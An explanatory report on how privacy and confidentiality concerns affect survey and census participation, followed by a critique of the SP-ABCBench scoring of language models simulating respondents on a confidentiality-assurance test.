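The hypothetical experiments record what people say they would do. To see what households did, researchers can match interviews to census records and check whether people who worry about privacy are less likely to send back the form. Because these worries are not randomly assigned, a link between worrying and not returning the form could have several explanations.

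### The 1990 census

The US Census Bureau expected 70% of households to mail back their 1990 census forms. By late April only 65% had done so, and the bureau needed about $118 million more to visit the rest. It commissioned a survey to find out why fewer households had responded than expected. *Lower Mail Response in the 1990 Census* (Fay, Bates and Moore, 1991) reports that a research centre at the University of Chicago interviewed people in 2,478 households, about 89% of those sampled, mostly in June and July.

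*The Impact of Privacy and Confidentiality Concerns on Survey Participation* (Singer, Mathiowetz and Couper, 1993) combined these interviews with the bureau's records of who had returned the form. Records are the better measure because people overstate their cooperation. In a parallel survey by the bureau, 80.1% of households said they had returned the form, but preliminary matching put the figure at 77.0%.

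People who worried about privacy and confidentiality were significantly less likely to have returned the form, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. The strength of the link differed between Black and white respondents. Singer and colleagues describe the impact as not very large, and Mayer reports that the worries accounted for about 3% of the variation between households in whether they replied.

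Three percent of the variance is a larger effect than it may sound. About 76% of the households in the study had returned the form. If the difference between the more worried half and the less worried half explained 3% of the variance, their return rates would be roughly 69% and 83%. A gap that large would matter a great deal to a census office if worry caused it.

### Attitudes before and after the 2000 form arrived

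For the 2000 census, Gallup telephoned one national sample between July and October 1999, before the forms went out, and another between April and July 2000, after households had received them. *Final Report on the 1999-2000 Surveys of Privacy Attitudes* (Singer, Van Hoewyk and colleagues, 2001) analyses the answers. About 61% of each sample took part, 3,655 people in all, and the Census Bureau matched 2,182 of them to census records. Around 86% of the matched households had returned the form by post.

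The table gives odds ratios for returning the form, calculated from the published coefficients. The analysis controlled for age, education, income and other characteristics.

| Predictor | Interviewed in 1999, before the form (95% interval) | Interviewed in 2000, after the form (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Received the long form instead of the short one | 0.44 (0.29 to 0.69) | 0.56 (0.39 to 0.83) |
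| Believes census data may be misused, per point | 1.17 (0.98 to 1.40) | 0.80 (0.68 to 0.94) |
| General concern about privacy, per point | 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) | 0.94 (0.88 to 1.01) |
| Sees the census as an invasion of privacy | 1.04 (0.60 to 1.78) | 1.14 (0.71 to 1.82) |

Among people interviewed in 2000, one extra point on the misuse measure would lower a return rate of 86% to about 83%. Getting the long form, which had many more questions, would lower the same 86% to about 78%. General concern about privacy was more weakly linked to returning the form, and the link disappeared when Singer and colleagues counted late forms as not returned. All the attitudes together raised the explained variance from 6.6% to 9.1%.

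Among people interviewed after the form arrived, those who feared misuse were less likely to return it. Among people interviewed in 1999, before it arrived, those who feared misuse were slightly more likely to return it. The difference between the two years is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002, calculated from the published coefficients). One explanation is that people who had already ignored the form cited misuse to justify themselves. The 1990 interviews have the same weakness, because they took place in the summer, when most people had already decided whether to return the form.

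The other explanation is that opinions had changed. A public row over the long form broke out in the first week after the forms arrived, so the worries people expressed in August 1999 may not have matched their worries the following spring. Martin (2006), in *Privacy Concerns and the Census Long Form*, points out that concern about privacy predictably rises during a census. If so, privacy worries did keep some people from replying, but those worries were new and came from the news. The two samples contained different people, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

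The matching probably hides part of the link, because the 40% of respondents who dropped out included many of the wariest. People could be matched only if they gave an interviewer their address, and those who saw the census as an invasion of privacy were less likely to end up in the analysis (odds ratio 0.55 in 1999 and 0.80 in 2000).

### From a link to an effect

Even if worry does keep people from replying, an assurance would have to reduce that worry to help, and the evidence that it can is poor. Before the 2000 census, the bureau ran a large publicity campaign that covered confidentiality, among other things. Afterward, more people knew that the law requires the bureau to keep answers confidential. But the share who thought it actually does so did not rise significantly, and neither did the share who trusted the bureau among those who knew the law. Singer and colleagues conclude that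 feelings were much harder to change than knowledge. Mayer describes surveys during that census in which people did not become more trusting after receiving mailings that contained assurances and explained the legal protections.

Asking people what would have persuaded them is no more reliable. After a test census in 1986, 43% of those who had not replied said they would have replied if they had been certain of confidentiality. But in Los Angeles, according to Mayer, people who had heard only the messages about confidentiality were no more likely to respond. The 1996 trial with 30,000 households, in which a more elaborate assurance made no difference, is more consistent with the Los Angeles result than with the 43%.

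The publicity itself shows how badly a simple comparison can mislead. Among people interviewed in 2000, return rates varied with the news they remembered about the census:

- 80.9% for those who remembered none
- 83.4% for those who remembered only positive news
- 88.5% for those who remembered both kinds
- 89.9% for those who remembered only negative news

Singer and colleagues suspect that people who had heard bad press were more likely to return their census forms because people who follow the news are also more likely to fill in forms, though they could not test this. The link between worrying about confidentiality and not returning the form could have a similar explanation. For example, a general distance from public life could make people both suspicious of the government and unlikely to answer its letters.

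When fewer households in Puerto Rico returned the 2000 census form than expected, the Census Bureau commissioned a telephone survey to find out why. Of the respondents, 65.6% believed the bureau protects confidentiality, compared with 25.1% in the rest of the United States. About a third of Puerto Rico's population had no telephone, so the survey may have missed sceptics. Still, distrust is not an obvious reason for the low return rate.

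### Whether people believe the promise

In 2000, 65.5% of Americans were not sure whether the Census Bureau protects the confidentiality of their answers, and only 9.4% said that it does not. They were more cynical when asked the more concrete question of whether other government agencies can get people's names and addresses along with their answers, with 42.0% saying yes and 17.3% correctly saying no.

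Some interviewers who promise confidentiality doubt that promise. In 1999 Mayer asked the bureau's interviewers whether another agency could get access to its data. 22% said yes and 26% were not sure, almost the same as in a survey ten years earlier.

The US Army looked into the reasons for such doubts. Savell (1993), in *An Investigation of Respondent Confidentiality Concerns in Army Surveys*, gave 40 soldiers a standard survey on topics from satisfaction with Army life to gambling, alcohol and drugs, and then discussed it with them in small groups. Eighteen usually believed the assurances in Army surveys, and 23 believed the one in the survey they had just filled in. Forty soldiers are too few for a reliable percentage, but 23 of 40 is close to the 58% from an Army-wide survey in 1990.

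The soldiers gave three reasons for doubt:

- However sincere the researchers were, somebody could always see a completed booklet. One soldier had noticed one lying face up on a sergeant's desk.
- Rank, unit, post, race and age could together identify a person who had not given a name.
- They saw no purpose in many of these background questions, so they assumed that the purpose was to identify them.

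The survey also asked for a social security number, in a booklet that promised not to trace answers back to anyone. The soldiers disliked this question more than any other. If it came last, they could leave it blank or invent a number, but if it came first, they might falsify their answers to sensitive questions instead. A covering letter from a three-star general did not change their trust, and most of them had only skimmed it.

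Asking for social security numbers can reduce response outside the Army too. In a census experiment cited by Mayer, asking for even one household member's number lowered the mail response by between 2% and 3%. The soldiers wanted the Army to drop the number, ask only for background details that the survey needed, and explain why it needed them.

### Doubt and inaccurate answers

Doubts about confidentiality can affect the answers of people who do take part. Soneson, Fazel and colleagues (2025), in *Are Adolescents Sensitive About Sensitive Data?*, analysed a 2023 health survey that 17,729 secondary school students in England completed at school without giving their names. On the last page, 21.4% said they had not believed the survey was confidential. Of these, 28.7%, or about 6% of all the students, said their doubt had kept them from answering with complete accuracy.

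The most common worry was that an adult at school would see the answers (31.1%). An assurance about data storage does little to ease that worry when a teacher is in the room. Overall, 46.0% of the students had at least one worry about privacy or the use of their data, and 13.4% said they had answered inaccurately because of one.

Students who doubted the confidentiality assurance did not consistently skip more questions. They were more likely than others to skip questions on child maltreatment (odds ratio 1.28), but less likely to skip those on depression and anxiety (0.81). Students who admitted to answering inaccurately skipped more questions on almost every sensitive topic. Soneson and colleagues also found that worried students reported more maltreatment, depression and disordered eating. People with more to hide may worry more about who will read their answers, although the data cannot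 show which came first. If so, a survey would be less accurate for the people with the worst problems.

These figures probably understate the doubt. The questions about worries came at the end of a survey that took about half an hour, and roughly 11,500 students probably didn't reach them. Others declined to take part. But the students were also judging their own honesty, and nobody knows which answers they changed or in which direction.

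In small professions, background questions alone can worry people. In *North American Genetic Counselors' Perceptions of Identifiability From Demographic Questions on Surveys*, Ramdaney, Czerwinski and Ashfaq (2026) asked 153 genetic counsellors, who advise patients about inherited conditions, about this. The United States has only about 6,900 genetic counsellors. If a training programme produces ten graduates a year, anyone who knows a respondent's programme and year of graduation can narrow the possibilities to ten people, and the region where the respondent works may be enough to identify them.

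Of the counsellors who answered the question, 68% had felt identifiable from such details in past surveys. The share was higher among those who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (79%) than among those who did not (59%). The details that worried them most were their year of graduation, their programme and where they lived or worked, which seem harmless individually. Twenty-one counsellors said they abandon a survey when they feel identifiable, and 29 said they finish it but skip questions or change answers. Most of the 29 skip questions, while a few give the answer they think the majority would choose.

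The sample was equal to only about 2% of the profession in the United States, and people with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to reply. But all 153 respondents take part in surveys at least sometimes, so the sample leaves out people who have stopped.

The soldiers and the counsellors both doubted the promise of confidentiality because of what the survey asked for, and better wording would not remove that doubt. Asking for age in ten-year bands, or leaving out the year of graduation, lowers the real risk of identification, and respondents can see that it does.

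### Revising the official pledge

US statistical agencies had to change their confidentiality assurances after Congress passed the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015. The act lets the Department of Homeland Security monitor electronic traffic to and from federal agencies, so people outside the statistical agency might see survey answers while looking for attacks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept its existing assurance paragraph and added one sentence, which cites the act and explains that screening transmitted data protects federal systems from malicious activity. The sentence does not mention Homeland Security, though other agencies tested versions that did.

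In the interviews that Edgar and colleagues describe, people first read the pledge with the new wording and talked about any concerns. The interviewers then gave everyone more detail about the monitoring and repeated the questions. The extra detail reassured some people who had been worried, but more of them stayed worried. Some people who had been calm stayed calm, but at all six agencies others became worried.

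The same fact could reassure one person and worry another because their opinions of the government differed. One reader felt safer knowing that Homeland Security was involved, while another concluded that hackers must already have broken in. Details that eased one worry could also raise another. A man who feared hacking was relieved to hear about the department, then wondered whether its employees would face the same penalties for leaks. Another person was content until the text mentioned contractors, who "could be terrorists for all I know".

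Some people were unconcerned because of a mistaken belief. One woman, for example, assumed that Homeland Security already had all her information. She was willing to take part, but her consent was hardly better informed than a refusal based on a misreading.

Edgar and colleagues propose tailoring, which means giving people only as much information as their concerns call for:

1. Everyone gets a short pledge with the content that the law requires.
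2. People who show no concern start the survey straight away.
3. If someone does show concern, the interviewer finds out what it is and answers that point only. On the web, a box could appear when a person lingers on the pledge and ask whether they have a question.
4. If the person is still worried, the interviewer tries again with further information.

Nobody in the project tested this procedure. The interviews didn't test it either, because the extra detail was not chosen to fit each person's worry, but they do suggest that its main benefit would be to avoid alarming people who were calm. Tailoring may also persuade some people to take part. In a 2018 online survey, a tailored appeal had some success with people who were about to drop out over confidentiality. But many people refuse without giving a reason, so the interviewer has no specific worry to address, and interviewers who improvise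 may say things that affect the answers.

The possible gain is also limited. In a health survey that Edgar and colleagues cite, about 13% of respondents expressed concerns about privacy. If tailored answers persuaded one in five people with such concerns to take part when they would otherwise have refused, participation would rise by 2.6 percentage points. A trial would need about 5,500 people in each group to detect that increase from a starting rate of 60%.

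## A benchmark test of simulated respondents and its scoring

Few survey organisations can afford trials with thousands of people in each group, so it would help if language models could replace some of the participants. In February 2026 Li and colleagues published SP-ABCBench, which compares simulated respondents with people on questions of security and privacy. The match was moderate overall, with average simulation quality scores between 50 and 64 out of 100. One of the 30 tests concerns confidentiality assurances, but its score is hard to interpret because the scoring formula doesn't compare the size of the simulated effect with the size of the human effect.

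### Thirty tests from fifteen studies

The tests come from 15 published studies of people. Li and colleagues chose studies that were widely cited or replicated, that they could recreate with text or images, and that reported a result for a whole group, such as an average or a difference between two conditions.

In four tests, the simulated respondents fill in an established attitude questionnaire, for example on privacy worries. The score falls as their average answer moves away from the published average. A gap of a quarter of a standard deviation lowers the score by 12.5 points, and a gap of two standard deviations reduces it to 0.

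Fifteen tests measure what Li et al. call coherence, or how closely the relationships between simulated respondents' answers match those between people's answers. For example, if security attitudes and security habits correlate at 0.45 among people and 0.30 among simulated respondents, the score is 70. Some of these tests cover differences between groups, such as the stronger security attitudes of older adults.

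The other eleven tests, including the one on confidentiality assurances, concern behaviour. Each simulated respondent reads one of two descriptions of a situation, which differ in a single detail, and chooses from a short list of actions. In one test, respondents have either an anonymous $10 gift card or a traceable $12 one and may swap it for the other kind. People in the original study tended to keep whichever card they had.

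Li and colleagues took the behaviour tests from a review article, *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2015). The review organises the research around three themes: people are unsure of the consequences of their privacy choices, their concern depends on the context, and companies and governments can influence it. Li et al. picked experiments that had found a measurable effect, so the benchmark contains no behaviour test in which people ignored the changed detail. A model that overreacts to every detail in the expected direction is therefore not penalised.

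### Twelve models and four kinds of persona

Li and colleagues report results for twelve models, although two of the twelve are GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning before it answers. They drew the simulated respondents from US census records, using four facts about each person (sex, age, education and income), and turned these into four kinds of persona:

- the four facts alone
- a biography of 120 to 150 words, written by a language model, with details such as a name, a job and hobbies
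- a biography that also describes the person's attitudes to security and privacy
- a biography written for the particular test, such as one of a man who accepts app permissions quickly when the app seems useful

The instructions ask the model to answer as the person would in real life and to think step by step before choosing an option.

The table gives each model's average over all 30 tests when the persona consisted of the four facts, followed by its rank among the twelve models for each kind of persona. The averages for GPT-5-Nano, Gemini-3.0-Flash, GPT-4.1-Nano, GPT-5-Mini and Qwen3-Next-80B are calculated from the group averages that Li and colleagues report.

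| Model | Average score, four facts | Rank, four facts | Rank, biography | Rank, biography with privacy attitudes | Rank, biography for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 63.6 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 61.0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 60.8 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 60.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60.0 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 59.8 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
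| GPT-5-Mini | 59.7 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 59.1 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 58.7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 58.5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 55.1 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.4 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 10 |

Nine of the twelve averages lie within 2.5 points of each other, so most of the ranking reflects small differences. The ranking also depends heavily on the persona. Gemini-3.0-Flash came first with one kind of biography and eleventh with another.

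Li and colleagues stress that smaller models often did better than larger ones. Among OpenAI's models, the smallest versions averaged 60.3 and the full-size ones 56.5. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4.1; without it, the full-size average is 59.5, from two GPT-5 runs. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite beat the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash by five points when the persona consisted of four facts, but the larger model ranked higher with two of the three kinds of biography. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that larger or newer models aren't reliably better. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), another test of simulated participants, also found that larger models did not reliably match people better.

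Li et al. suspect that more capable models give answers that are too sensible. People make many privacy decisions quickly while doing something else, and a model that reasons carefully may not reproduce those decisions. The results cannot show how the stronger models released since these tests would score, but nothing in the table suggests that more capability would be enough.

The kind of persona hardly changed the overall average, which stayed between 58.7 and 59.5, because gains on some tests offset losses on others. Biographies written for the test gave the best results for behaviour (58.6) and the worst for attitudes (54.5, compared with 71.9 for biographies that described privacy attitudes). When asked whether they shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away, 754 of 759 simulated respondents with test-specific biographies gave the highest of five answers. With the more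 general privacy biographies, 461 did, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

### Telling the model how people decide

Li and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, which they call theory-informed. It draws on two ideas about privacy decisions. The first is that people weigh the benefits of disclosing something against the risks, much as the benefit-cost theory of survey participation assumes. The second, bounded rationality, is that people have limited time and attention and settle for a choice that seems good enough. In the added text, Li and colleagues ask the model to answer like someone who makes quick judgments and values convenience as well as privacy. This text follows an instruction to think step by step, which conflicts with the request for quick judgments.

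Four models took the tests with and without the added text. With it, the average score rose by 2.6 points. Scores rose by 3.1 on behaviour tests and 3.4 on coherence tests, but fell by 1.9 on attitude tests. Real people tend to describe themselves in questionnaires as more careful than they are, so a model that hedges its answers about attitudes resembles them less.

The added text changed the stated reasons more than the decisions. In a test about admitting to shoplifting, the word "benefit" appeared in 13 of 100 explanations with the standard prompt and in 61 of 100 with the longer one. The number who chose not to disclose rose from 79 to 90.

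Part of the added text comes close to telling simulated respondents how to answer the confidentiality test. It includes the line "Don't assume participation is automatically good, or that caution always means refusal". It also describes refusal as natural when a request feels "slightly off", which fairly describes a long promise of confidentiality for a harmless survey. If the longer prompt made simulated respondents turn down that survey, they might only be following the instructions. Li and colleagues do not report the longer prompt's effect on this test.

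### The invitation to a "Citizens' Survey"

In the confidentiality test, each simulated respondent is told of an invitation to a "Citizens' Survey", with a general description that suggests a neutral and non-threatening topic. Half also read a sentence that mentions "an elaborate confidentiality assurance" and a one-page description of how the researchers would safeguard the data. All respondents then choose between "Willing to attend" and "Unwilling to attend".

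The human experiment is the Viernheim study, where 41.9% agreed to take part without an assurance and 22.2% agreed with an assurance and a leaflet. Li and colleagues count a simulation as getting the direction right if it also shows lower participation with the assurance.

Their measure is the participation ratio, *r*, which is the participation rate without the assurance divided by the rate with it. They turn it into a score in this way:

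- If *r* is 1 or less, the score is 50 × *r*.
- If *r* is between 1 and 100, the score is 50 + 50 × ln(*r*) / ln(100), where ln is the natural logarithm.
- If *r* is above 100, the score is 100.

If the assurance makes no difference, *r* is 1 and the score is 50. Above that point, each doubling of *r* adds about 7.5 points. The result from Viernheim scores as follows:

1. The ratio is 41.9 / 22.2 = 1.89.
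2. Its logarithm is 0.64, and the logarithm of 100 is 4.61.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.138, and 50 times that is 6.9.
4. The score is 50 + 6.9, or about 57.

A simulation that matched the people of Viernheim exactly would therefore score 57 out of 100. To score 100, it would need participation to be a hundred times higher without the assurance than with it. If 41.9% accepted the plain invitation, only 0.4% could accept the one with the assurance.

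### Direction without size

Li and colleagues write that they score behaviour simulations in general on whether a result matches "the published direction and magnitude". But the printed formula contains no published value, so it can only reflect the direction and reward larger effects. Their descriptions of the individual tests are also inconsistent. For the gift cards and three other behaviour tests, they write that a ratio closer to the published one indicates better alignment, but for the confidentiality test they write only that a ratio above 1 matches the published direction. The code, which they promise to release with the raw answers, would show which description is right. The scores calculated here hold only if the code follows the printed formula.

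A score could easily take the human result into account. The last column of the next table uses 100 × (1 − |ln(*r*) − ln(1.89)| / (2 × ln(1.89))), with a minimum of 0. A simulation scores 100 if its ratio, *r*, equals the human ratio of 1.89, and 50 if the assurance has no effect. The participation rates in the table are invented, except those in the first row.

| Simulated result | Accept without assurance | Accept with assurance | *r* | Printed formula | Compared with the human ratio |
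|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Viernheim | 41.9% | 22.2% | 1.89 | 57 | 100 |
| Everyone accepts | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| Same fall in points from a higher start | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 53 | 69 |
| Almost nobody accepts | 2% | 1% | 2.00 | 58 | 95 |
| The assurance attracts people | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 33 | 18 |
| Large drop | 100% | 10% | 10 | 75 | 0 |
| Extreme drop | 100% | 1% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

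Under the printed formula, a simulation in which the assurance drives away nine people in ten scores far better than an exact copy of the human result. The alternative score corrects this, but both scores depend only on the ratio of the two participation rates, so a simulation in which almost everyone refuses can look like a good match, as the fourth row shows. A better measure would compare each participation rate with the corresponding human rate.

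The formula also treats increases and decreases in participation differently. If an assurance raised participation by as much as it lowered it in Viernheim, *r* would be 0.53 and the score would be 26. That is 24 points below the score for no effect, while the human result is 7 points above it.

#### What the published scores mean

The formula can also be reversed to estimate the simulated effects from the published behaviour scores. The median score across all models, personas and tests was 51.51, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15, for example 46% choosing an action in one condition and 40% in the other. At least half of the 528 results therefore showed an effect no larger than that in the expected direction, no effect, or an effect in the wrong direction.

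High scores mean very large effects. In one test, people disclose embarrassing things more readily on a casual web page than on a professional-looking one. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 76.14 on this test with the four-fact personas, so its simulated respondents disclosed about 11 times as often on the casual page. Li and colleagues cite this as an example of a high-quality simulation, and the model's explanations did resemble the human ones. But their illustration of the formula uses rates of 70% and 50%, a ratio of 1.4, which would score only 54.

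They also report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests with the theory-informed prompt. Under the formula, a score above 95 requires a ratio above 63, which would be extraordinary in an experiment with people. They link only one score above 95 to a named test, and that score, 96.71, is for a coherence test, where the formula does contain a published value.

Their general guide to the scores therefore doesn't work for behaviour. They write that a score of around 60 typically means that a simulation gets the direction of an effect right but misses its size or makes people too alike. On the confidentiality test, a score of 60 would mean a ratio of 2.5, a stronger effect than in Viernheim. Gains from the theory-informed prompt are ambiguous too, because the simulated respondents may have behaved more like people or only reacted more strongly in the expected direction.

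Li and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the settings of the scoring formulas. They varied three tolerances, which determine how fast a score falls as a result moves away from the published value, and the ranking of the models barely changed. They did not vary the cap of 100 in the behaviour formula, which has no tolerance. With a cap of 10, the human result from Viernheim would score 64.

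#### An uncertain human result

The target would be uncertain even with a better formula, because the Viernheim agreement rates come from 125 people. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 3.3, and every value in that range would score between 51 and 63.

The human score would also change with the choice of experiment. If the benchmark had used the questionnaires that people in Viernheim actually returned (25.8% against 19.0%), the human score would be 53. The Konstanz students, who got a long or a short privacy notice, would score about 50. The odds ratio of 1.33 from the review of postal trials, which is probably too favourable to assurances, would raise a 30% response rate to 36% and give a score of 41, on the opposite side of 50 from the Viernheim result. *Confidentiality assurances and response* found no general effect of stronger assurances, so a simulation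 that scores 50 may be closer to how people usually behave than one that scores 57.

Li and colleagues report no significance tests for the scores. They argue that repeated runs of the same model give nearly the same answers, so they could make any difference significant by running more simulations. That is a fair reason not to test differences between runs, but the human results are still uncertain, and eleven behaviour tests are few for ranking twelve models.

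### What the simulated respondents read

The prompt describes the assurance as elaborate but does not include its text. People in Viernheim received a letter and a leaflet about data protection, and could react to the wording, the legal language or the extra sheet of paper. The prompt also describes the survey topic as non-threatening. Both are researchers' descriptions of the materials, which people who get a survey invitation do not see.

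Calling the topic non-threatening also makes it harder to apply the explanation that Hippler and colleagues gave for the human result, that an unrequested promise makes people suspect delicate questions. That explanation requires some doubt about the topic, and the benchmark prompt removes most of it. A little doubt is still possible because the prompt states only that the description suggests a harmless topic. But a model that ignores the assurance here may simply be accepting that the topic is harmless.

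The simulated population is different too. For the behaviour tests, Li and colleagues matched the personas to the demographic profile of American internet users, while the Viernheim sample came from a German town's register of residents. The prompt mentions neither Germany nor 1988, when West Germans were still arguing about the census. A model will probably simulate a present-day American, who often sees privacy notices and may not find one remarkable.

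The decision also differs from the one in Viernheim. Many of the people there who did not agree may never have read the leaflet, whereas every simulated respondent reads the whole description and thinks about it before choosing. The invitation does not name a sponsor or say how long the survey will take, so there is little to weigh apart from the assurance. Nothing happens after someone accepts, so the test can't reproduce how the gap in Viernheim shrank once people had to return a questionnaire.

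Researchers could fix the first two problems by giving the model the actual letter, with or without the leaflet, and leaving out any comment on the topic. They could also ask, in a separate run, how personal the simulated respondents expect the questions to be. In the 1990 experiment with Mannheim students, the leaflet made people expect more personal questions. If the leaflet changed participation but not expectations in the simulation, the model would have reproduced the human result for a different reason.

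### Protection that attracts and protection that deters

Two other behaviour tests in SP-ABCBench also add a sign of protection, but their published effect is the opposite. In one, people see a sign-up page with or without a link to a privacy policy, and they give real information more often when the link is there. In the other, people are more willing to sign up for a service that sends location-based coupons to their phone when they learn that a privacy law protects them. Unlike the confidentiality test, both show the sign of protection itself, either in a screenshot with the link or in a sentence naming the law.

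A model could do well on those two tests by following the simple rule that protection makes people more willing, but the same rule gives the wrong answer on the confidentiality test. The table shows the scores for three such rules, assuming that a rule predicting more willingness moves the participation rate from 40% to 60% and one predicting less moves it from 60% to 40%.

| Rule | Privacy-policy link | Privacy law | Confidentiality assurance | Average |
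|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection always attracts | 54 | 54 | 33 | 47 |
| Protection always deters | 33 | 33 | 54 | 40 |
| Protection makes no difference | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The rule that ignores protection has the highest average because the formula subtracts more for predicting the wrong direction than it adds for predicting the right one. To beat it, a model has to distinguish situations where protection reassures people from those where it makes them suspicious. A single average over the three tests would not show whether the model had done this.

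The privacy-policy test shows how much the persona can determine the answer. The counts below are out of 100 simulated respondents per condition.

| Persona | Gave false or partial information, no link | Gave false or partial information, with link |
|---|---|---|
| Biography with privacy attitudes | 99–100 | 99–100 |
| Biography written for the test | 100 | 21 |

With the first kind of biography, the simulated respondents distrusted every page. With the second, the link changed the behaviour of 79 in 100, one of whom wrote, "I'm comfortable using my real name". Li and colleagues describe the second result as close to the published effect, but in that simulation nobody gave real information without the link. That would be odd among real people, and the scoring formula cannot penalise it.

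It also leaves the ratio undefined, since 79% would have to be divided by 0%. Li and colleagues do not explain how they handle a rate of zero, but treating the ratio as above the cap would give a perfect score. The problem is worse for the first persona, whose score could depend on a single person. If one person in 100 gave real information with the link and nobody did without it, the same treatment would give a score of 100. If one person did so without the link and nobody did with it, the ratio and the score would both be 0.

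Another weakness of the test-specific biographies is that they may contain part of the decision before the test begins. The model that writes them is told what kind of situation the person will face and asked to describe how that person tends to behave in it. In the confidentiality test, a biography of someone who trusts organisations with clear data rules would favour accepting the invitation that includes the assurance, which is the wrong answer.

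Something similar happened in the test with the professional and casual web pages, which most resembles the confidentiality test because a sign of seriousness puts people on their guard in both. With the four-fact personas, Gemini-2.5-Flash produced a huge effect in the right direction. With the test-specific biographies, it produced a huge effect in the wrong direction. It scored 1.05, meaning its simulated respondents disclosed nearly 50 times as often on the professional page as on the casual one. They trusted the professional survey and were suspicious of the casual quiz because they did not know who had made it.

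One of the printed behaviour ratios seems to be inverted. In the original experiment, people disclosed more when they could decide which of their answers the researchers would publish. Li et al. define the ratio as disclosure with little control divided by disclosure with more control, and write that a value above 1 matches this result, but the human result would give a value below 1. If the code uses the printed definition, simulations that behave like people score worse on this test, and the reversals that Li et al. report there could be partly due to a scoring error. The ratio for the confidentiality test is not inverted.

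### No published score for the confidentiality test

Li and colleagues don't report a separate score for the confidentiality test. They report averages over all eleven behaviour tests and give examples from a few of the other tests. The article therefore doesn't show whether any of the 48 combinations of model and persona reproduced the human result, or whether assurances attracted the simulated respondents, deterred them or made no difference. Gemini-3.0-Flash had the best behaviour average, 67.07, but it could have reached that with very large effects on a few other tests and a reversed effect on this one.

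The participation rates behind each score would be more useful than the scores. If nearly all the simulated respondents accept both invitations, the model is probably agreeable, and the test reveals little about the effect of assurances. If acceptance falls from about 40% to about 20%, the result resembles the one from Viernheim, and the next question is whether the cause is the same.

The benchmark cannot show whether simulated respondents infer from the assurance that the questions will be sensitive, because its only survey invitation concerns a harmless topic. A model might decline the invitation with the assurance because it treats any mention of data as a risk, or because a longer description suggests more effort. Either habit would produce an effect in the right direction without any inference about the questions. Repeating the test with a survey on debt or sexual behaviour would help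 to separate these explanations. If the simulated respondents reason as Hippler and colleagues think people do, the assurance should lower participation in the harmless survey but not in the sensitive one. If they treat any mention of data as a risk, it should lower participation in both.

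## Other evidence on how language models stand in for respondents

Apart from SP-ABCBench, no published study appears to have tested whether simulated respondents react to a confidentiality assurance as people do. The other evidence is indirect and covers how well models predict people's answers, how they handle refusals, and whether they react too strongly when researchers change a detail.

The role of a confidentiality promise depends on how the model is used. When a model plays a person, it has to predict how that person would respond to the promise. A browser agent, a program that operates a web browser on someone's behalf, may fill in a survey for a person who never sees the promise. Researchers also ask models to answer questionnaires as themselves, in which case there is no person whose identity could be disclosed.

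### Predicting people's answers

In the study closest in subject, *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a person's earlier answers to a privacy survey and had it write a short persona. The model then used the persona to predict answers it already had, and revised the text when the predictions were wrong. With the finished personas, the model predicted new answers with up to 87% accuracy. Across five data sets, it was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than a model with no information about the person.

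These figures look better than the SP-ABCBench averages of 50 to 64, but they aren't directly comparable, because accuracy counts individual answers while the benchmark scores results for whole groups. The personas also contained the person's own past choices. Personas built from one survey could reproduce the overall results of another from a few years earlier or later, but they did worse when the surveys were almost a decade apart. This may limit how well they could simulate the German postal experiment, which took place in 1988.

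A model can also predict most individuals correctly and still get the total wrong. Suppose 70% of people would accept an invitation. A model that predicts acceptance for everyone is right about 70% of individuals, but it puts the acceptance rate at 100%. A model that predicts acceptance for a random 70% gets the total right, but is right about individuals only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) similarly reports that prompts that matched more individual answers could make the overall distribution less realistic.

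Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, used profiles of 522 real Koreans in their thirties, each with 65 items such as education and taste in the arts. Three models predicted whether each person would go to a concert if they could name their own price, and how much they would pay. The models predicted attendance correctly for 57% to 79% of people, but the amount for only 5% to 22%.

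Choi et al. describe the group-level results as reasonable. They checked whether characteristics such as education pushed the models' choices in the same direction as people's. The directions agreed in 55% to 66% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to between 72% and 86% when the researchers added each person's real earlier answers to the conversation. Much of the success therefore came from the human data.

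Richer profiles also helped in a study of retirement. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain with two kinds of persona. One had seven facts, such as age and income, and the other also had the person's answers to about 175 survey questions. The short personas gave answers too close to the average and answered too many financial knowledge questions correctly. The longer ones had the same faults to a lesser degree.

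Garzón et al. then tried to reproduce an American finding that thinking about the future, tolerating financial risk and knowing about finance predict retirement saving. The short personas reproduced the link between each trait and saving. Only the longer ones reproduced the interactions, in which the effect of one trait depends on another, and even they got some sizes and directions wrong. Theories of confidentiality assurances also predict interactions, since the effect of an assurance should depend on the topic and on how much a person worries about privacy. Personas with only a few demographic facts may therefore miss the most important pattern in how people respond to assurances.

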